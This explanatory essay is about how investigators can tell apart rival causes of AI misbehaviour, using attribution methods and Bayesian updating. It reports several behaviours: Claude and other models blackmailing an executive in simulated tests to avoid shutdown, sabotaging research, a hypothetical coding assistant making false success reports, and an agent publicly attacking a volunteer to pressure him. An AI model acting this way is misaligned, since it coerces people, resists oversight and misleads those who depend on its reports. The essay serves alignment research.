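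*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to leave out an attempt. One can replay the recorded later attempts with the changed model, or let the changed model generate new ones. The estimated effect of the attempt can have opposite signs in the two cases. In Rege's example, a learner tries the worse of two options and gets no reward. With the later data fixed, ignoring this attempt seems to improve the final model. But the attempt had steered the learner toward the better option, so a learner that ignored it would have explored less efficiently and ended up worse.

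Rege proves that investigators cannot in general determine what would happen with new attempts, even from complete information about replays. They can work it out from the logs if the model affects later data only through its own outputs and the original model could have produced any output that the changed model might. These conditions may roughly hold when the tasks and graders stay fixed. They do not hold if the tasks depend on the model in some unknown way, for example because users ask different things once the model behaves differently. Replays and new attempts give similar answers when the learning rate is small and the model keeps trying a range of outputs.

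If D preempted R, removing D and replaying the recorded attempts still leaves R with nothing to reinforce, so the habit disappears and D looks necessary. If the changed model writes new attempts instead, R produces the habit, which correctly shows that D was not necessary. The replay comes closer to showing which cause operated because, much like Halpern and Pearl's definition, it keeps R as inactive as it was in the original run.

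*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of an attempt over several rounds of training, including its effect on later attempts. The paper tests these estimates on two simulated robots, retraining with new attempts each time. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, better than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14 but still weak. Including the effect on later attempts made almost no difference, perhaps because the test covered only two rounds, which left little time for that effect to build up. In a separate task, landing a simulated spacecraft, some attempts that seemed harmful at first proved helpful over a longer period.

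Researchers have also applied such methods to language models, mostly to choose better training data. When Liu and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write less toxic text, removing attempts with harmful scores made training more than three times as fast. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution for the same purpose. These results show that the scores are useful, but a filter can work well by removing generally bad attempts even if it ranks the causes of a particular failure poorly.

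For the coding assistant, the suspected cause is a reward rather than a set of examples, so investigators need to divide the effect of each attempt among its rewards, as they can with the push in the reward logs. In simple reinforcement learning methods, the effect is proportional to the attempt's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average for that task. If an attempt with a false report gets 0.3 more from R than the average attempt at that task, investigators can multiply that 0.3 by the step size and TracIn's product of gradients, then add up the results over all attempts.

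The total would be near zero if D preempted R and positive if both operated. Many training methods divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards or limit the size of each update, so the parts no longer add up exactly. None of the retraining tests above split the effect by reward, so investigators would first have to try the calculation on a small model in which they had planted the cause.

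## How to tell competing explanations apart

A successful rerun, a reward log showing higher rewards for false reports, and a high attribution score are all evidence that grader R caused the failure. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely investigators would have been to find the same things if R had not caused it. The hypothetical team concluded that R was the cause before anyone had tested D alone. That test later produced nearly as many false reports as the rerun with R, so the two reruns together gave hardly any reason to favor R over D as the cause.

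### Listing rivals and their predictions

Investigators can avoid this mistake by writing down the rival explanations before they choose an experiment. People tend to leave out two kinds because neither points to one component to delete. The failure may have no single cause, for example because it needs both R and D, or the training may have had a gap that left habits from pretraining in place.

The next step is to find a measurement whose expected result differs between the explanations. The table shows how common false reports should be if each explanation is correct.

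| Explanation | Training with R alone | Training with neither | Checkpoint just before R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R caused the habit | common | rare | rare |
| D caused the habit | rare or common | rare | common |
| The habit needs both | rare | rare | rare |
| A gap in training | common | common | common |

The team first trained on R alone, which is a poor way to separate R from D. The checkpoint separates them much better. The control rerun was also more useful than the team realized. Nobody had added anything to it that teaches honest reporting, so if a gap had caused the habit, the control would have shown the habit too, but its rate was only 1%.

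The team should test R and D with the same number of setups, seeds and training steps, and decide beforehand what will count as a success. Suppose a signal that didn't cause the original failure still has a 20% chance of reproducing it in any one experimental setup. If the team tries five setups for R and one for D, R has a 67% chance of at least one success and D only 20%, even if neither caused the original failure. The team can also test a few graders that the company never used in the original run. If most of those also produce false reports, a success with R is only weak evidence that R caused the original failure.

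It is harder to test whether a gap in training caused the failure than whether a reward did. Investigators can retrain without the reward, but to test a gap they have to add what they think the training lacked, and the addition may help for some other reason. Training another copy on the same amount of unrelated data at least shows whether extra training alone would have helped.

Finally, some probability must go to explanations that nobody has thought of. Any estimate of it is rough, because it is hard to say what an unknown cause predicts, but assigning none amounts to claiming that the list of explanations is complete.

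### A worked example

Investigators can use Bayes's rule to calculate how much each result should change their minds. They multiply the probability of each explanation by the probability of the result under that explanation, then divide by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Return to the time before the first rerun, and suppose that the team gives R a probability of 0.5, D 0.3 and everything else 0.2. (All these numbers are invented.) The calculation treats the explanations as exclusive, so "everything else" includes cases in which R and D both contributed. If R caused the habit, a rerun with R will reproduce it with probability 0.95. If R didn't, the rerun may still succeed, with probability 0.6. After a success, the probability that R was the cause is

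(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.475 / 0.775 = 0.61

A good reproduction has raised the probability that R was the cause from 0.5 to only 0.61. The team then examines the saved checkpoints and finds that the false reports began when the company switched R on. This finding has a probability of 0.8 if R was the cause. The probability is 0.1 if D was the cause, because D came earlier, and 0.2 under the remaining explanations, because new tasks and other rewards began at the same time as R.

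| Explanation | At the start | After the reproduction | After the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The trace distinguishes R from D far better than the reproduction does, because the trace is eight times as likely under R as under D, while the reproduction is only about 1.6 times as likely.

The most important number in the reproduction is 0.6, the chance that R would have reproduced the failure even if it had not caused the original one. The higher this chance, the less evidence a successful reproduction provides that R was the cause.

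| Chance of reproduction if R is innocent | Probability of R after a success |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |

A grader that strongly rewards confident reports would probably teach almost any model to overclaim, so a real R might belong near the bottom of this table. A failed rerun would have been much more informative than a successful one. It would have lowered R from 0.5 to 0.11, if the rerun was close enough to the original to justify the 0.95.

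Rerunning with more seeds doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the 0.6 reflects a 63% chance that R can produce the habit if it didn't cause the original one, and a 95% chance that a rerun succeeds if R can produce it. The first success already shows that R can produce the habit. Ten successes in ten reruns are stronger evidence of that, but if R can produce the habit, they are equally likely whether or not it caused the original one. The probability that R was the cause therefore stays at 0.61.

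The team would learn more by running the same test on D. If the rerun with D also succeeds, and the same two probabilities apply to it, R falls to 0.54 and D rises to 0.32, which restores the 5 to 3 ratio they had before either rerun. If the rerun with D fails, R rises to 0.77, a larger increase than R's own successful rerun produced.

The probability set aside for other causes matters when the evidence fits none of the named explanations. Instead of the trace, the team might have found that the base model already made false reports on 12% of tasks. If this finding has a probability of 0.01 under either R or D and 0.3 under the other explanations, the probability of "everything else" rises from 0.15 to 0.85. A team that had considered only R and D would still have given R a probability of 0.73, because the finding is equally unlikely under both.

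### Three explanations for Claude's blackmail

Anthropic had to choose between rival causes when it investigated why its Claude 4 models attempted blackmail in tests. The original study, described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, used only simulations and fictional people. In the best-known scenario, Claude Opus 4 has access to a company's email and learns that the executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at the same rate, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

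These figures are already evidence about the cause. A mistake in Anthropic's own rewards could not explain why other companies' models did the same. The companies may have made similar mistakes, but their models were also tested in the same scenario and trained on much of the same internet text.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: faulty safety rewards, spillover from other training, and gaps in the safety training. They thought the gaps were largely responsible.

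Part of their evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The researchers think that safety training had shaped the character called Claude, and that under another name the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. This result helps to separate the explanations because, if rewards had taught Claude to misbehave, one would expect it to misbehave at least as often under its own name, unless it had learned the habit on tasks that never mention the name. Much capability training may consist of such tasks. The model also still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude.

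For a second kind of evidence, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words or word fragments) of fictional stories about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. They then trained it on ordinary chat transcripts and compared it with a model trained without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail or the other tests.

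They also tested the effect of reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them with documents about the constitution, and trained each with rewards for harmless behavior. The versions that started out better stayed better, and even the baseline improved. Blackmail should have become more common if those rewards had encouraged it. In a shorter account for general readers, Kutasov and colleagues describe a scaled-down run in which misaligned behavior decreased only slightly and leveled off early. This fits well with the explanation that training left a gap, because it suggests that the training neither taught the behavior nor did much to remove it.

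The blackmail tests required tools, which the safety training had almost entirely lacked. In the most direct test of this gap, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to their existing safety tasks but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, its behavior in the tests improved slightly but significantly faster during training. Because the researchers made both changes together, the published result doesn't show which one mattered.

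Finally, they compared several training datasets as remedies. The first three rows below give average rates across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row gives rates for blackmail only, from an experiment with a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with the others.

| Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 22% | 15% |
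| Similar scenarios, with replies that reason about ethics | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with fictional stories | 65% | 19% |

### Why a working remedy may not reverse the cause

The comparison of datasets is some evidence against the simplest version of the gap explanation. If the model had only lacked examples of good conduct in such situations, about 10,000 of them should have helped a great deal, but they removed less than a third of the misbehavior. The advice dataset worked far better with about a tenth as much text, even though it contained only conversations with users who faced a dilemma themselves. It was also chat without tools, which was supposedly the weakness of the original training.

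Kutasov and colleagues explain this by saying the model has to learn why an action is right. They report that the rate was 19%, instead of about 1%, when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better. This is convincing evidence about what makes a good remedy. As an account of the cause, however, their explanation redefines the gap from missing situations to missing reasons. If investigators can redefine the gap after seeing which remedy works, the claim that a gap caused the failure is difficult to refute.

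A remedy can also work without touching the cause. A comment on *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical online essay about the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about, offers two other explanations that fit the results of training on positive stories. In one, Claude had read many stories about people blackmailing people, and it put itself in the place of a resentful employee because the scenario was full of obvious plot devices. In the other, reinforcement learning had given Claude a weak drive for power, and Claude could tell that blackmail would serve it. In both cases, training on many stories about admirable AIs could have overwhelmed the original tendency. The success of the stories is likely under every explanation, so it barely favors any of them.

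In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing a suspected cause with applying a remedy. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters whose pretraining data differed in its coverage of AI. One model had ordinary data. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhuman characters. Two more had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of questions, only some of which involved situations covered by the synthetic documents.

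| Pretraining data | Misaligned answers, situations covered | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI, the suspected cause, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 14 points on the first set of questions, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. Someone who tried only the good examples and used their effect to estimate the harm done by the existing text would have overestimated that harm by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the misaligned answers remained after the discussion of AI was removed, so something else in the data or the questions must have contributed to them.

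After all four models had the same chat training, however, the one that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. An investigator who compared only the finished models might have concluded that the documents improved the model's behavior.

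These experiments come closest to a removal run for the pretraining explanation, but they used models very different from Claude. The models were too small to use tools or carry out a plan, so the questions measured only which action they preferred. Because training each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, the researchers could not repeat it with other seeds. The filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect was due to stories about evil machines.

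### The best reply from Anthropic's evidence

Kutasov and colleagues have a good answer to the objection about remedies, because two of their findings don't depend on a remedy. The name effect appeared in Claude Sonnet 4 as Anthropic had released it, and the baseline model improved during reinforcement learning without any special documents. Both results would be surprising if the safety rewards had taught Claude to blackmail. The experiment with tools adds further support, because it changed what the researchers thought was missing and kept the requests the same.

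The stories show that a remedy exists, and also that what a model expects of AIs before its chat training can affect how it behaves afterward. The two models differed only in the earlier documents, and the ordinary chat training that followed did not erase the effect. Another commenter on the essay points out that why Claude blackmails and how to fix it are separate questions. Expectations from pretraining could be the cause even if the best fix is something else, such as training on ethical advice.

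This reply succeeds against the explanation that safety rewards taught the behavior. It is much weaker against spillover from capability training, because the reinforcement learning included only harmlessness tasks. A fairer test would run the same comparison with the coding and other capability tasks from Claude 4's training. If blackmail became more common during that training, the spillover explanation would regain much of its lost plausibility. The stories and documents were introduced during later fine-tuning, where their effect may differ from that of similar text scattered through pretraining.

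The evidence also doesn't show whether the blackmail comes from stories about evil AIs or stories about human blackmailers. One simple test would be to give the base model the same scenario with a human employee in the AI's place. If the employee resorts to blackmail about as often as the AI does, the plot matters more than what the model expects of AIs. Another test would be to keep the AI and the threat of shutdown but put the affair among many irrelevant secrets, so that the scenario no longer suggests how the story should continue. If the cause is instead a drive for power from reinforcement learning, the tendency should be weak in the base model, grow during training, and show up in situations with no dramatic plot.

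Investigators would need an older model for such tests because, as Kutasov and colleagues report, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored zero on the blackmail test. Those scores don't prove that Anthropic removed the cause. It trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Anthropic (2026) continued to look for related failures that summer in models from six developers. As a warning, it cites a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library, to make him change his mind.

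### What Anthropic claimed and what the press reported

Anthropic's explanation contains three increasingly specific claims. The first is that the blackmail came mainly from pretraining and that safety training failed to suppress it. The second is that the important part of pretraining was what the model learned about how AIs behave. The third is that it learned this from science fiction and similar text about evil AIs. The evidence is weaker for each successive claim. The name effect and the stories partly support the second, but no experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* removed science fiction from a model's training or compared it with other kinds of text.

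Kutasov and colleagues accordingly wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic's post on social media was less careful. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes it as saying that the company believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The post still hedged with the word "believe", but this claim reached the largest audience of the three even though it had been tested the least.

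Much of the press coverage then dropped Anthropic's hedge. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) states the cause as fact in its headline, although the article says only that Anthropic thinks it has found the reason. Leslie's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* says that, according to the company's results, science fiction writers are "the culprit". The text of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is more accurate than its headline, because it reports what Anthropic "says it thinks" and quotes the words "most likely".

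The Next Web states that the company "has traced" the behavior to science fiction and that Claude did what the stories said it would do, though it later concedes that this explanation may be incomplete. It also describes the remedy as stories in which AI characters face the same kinds of scenario and choose differently. But Kutasov and colleagues say that their stories were not specifically about blackmail or the tests, and that many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The article's error hides the most interesting part of the result, because stories that rehearsed the test would have shown only that a model can learn the right answer to it.

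Deleting science fiction from the training data might not stop Claude's blackmail, even though headlines blamed science fiction for it. When Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI from the training data of small models, 31% of the models' answers were still misaligned, compared with 9% when they added examples of AI behaving well. If Claude learned blackmail from stories about people, deleting stories about machines would do even less.
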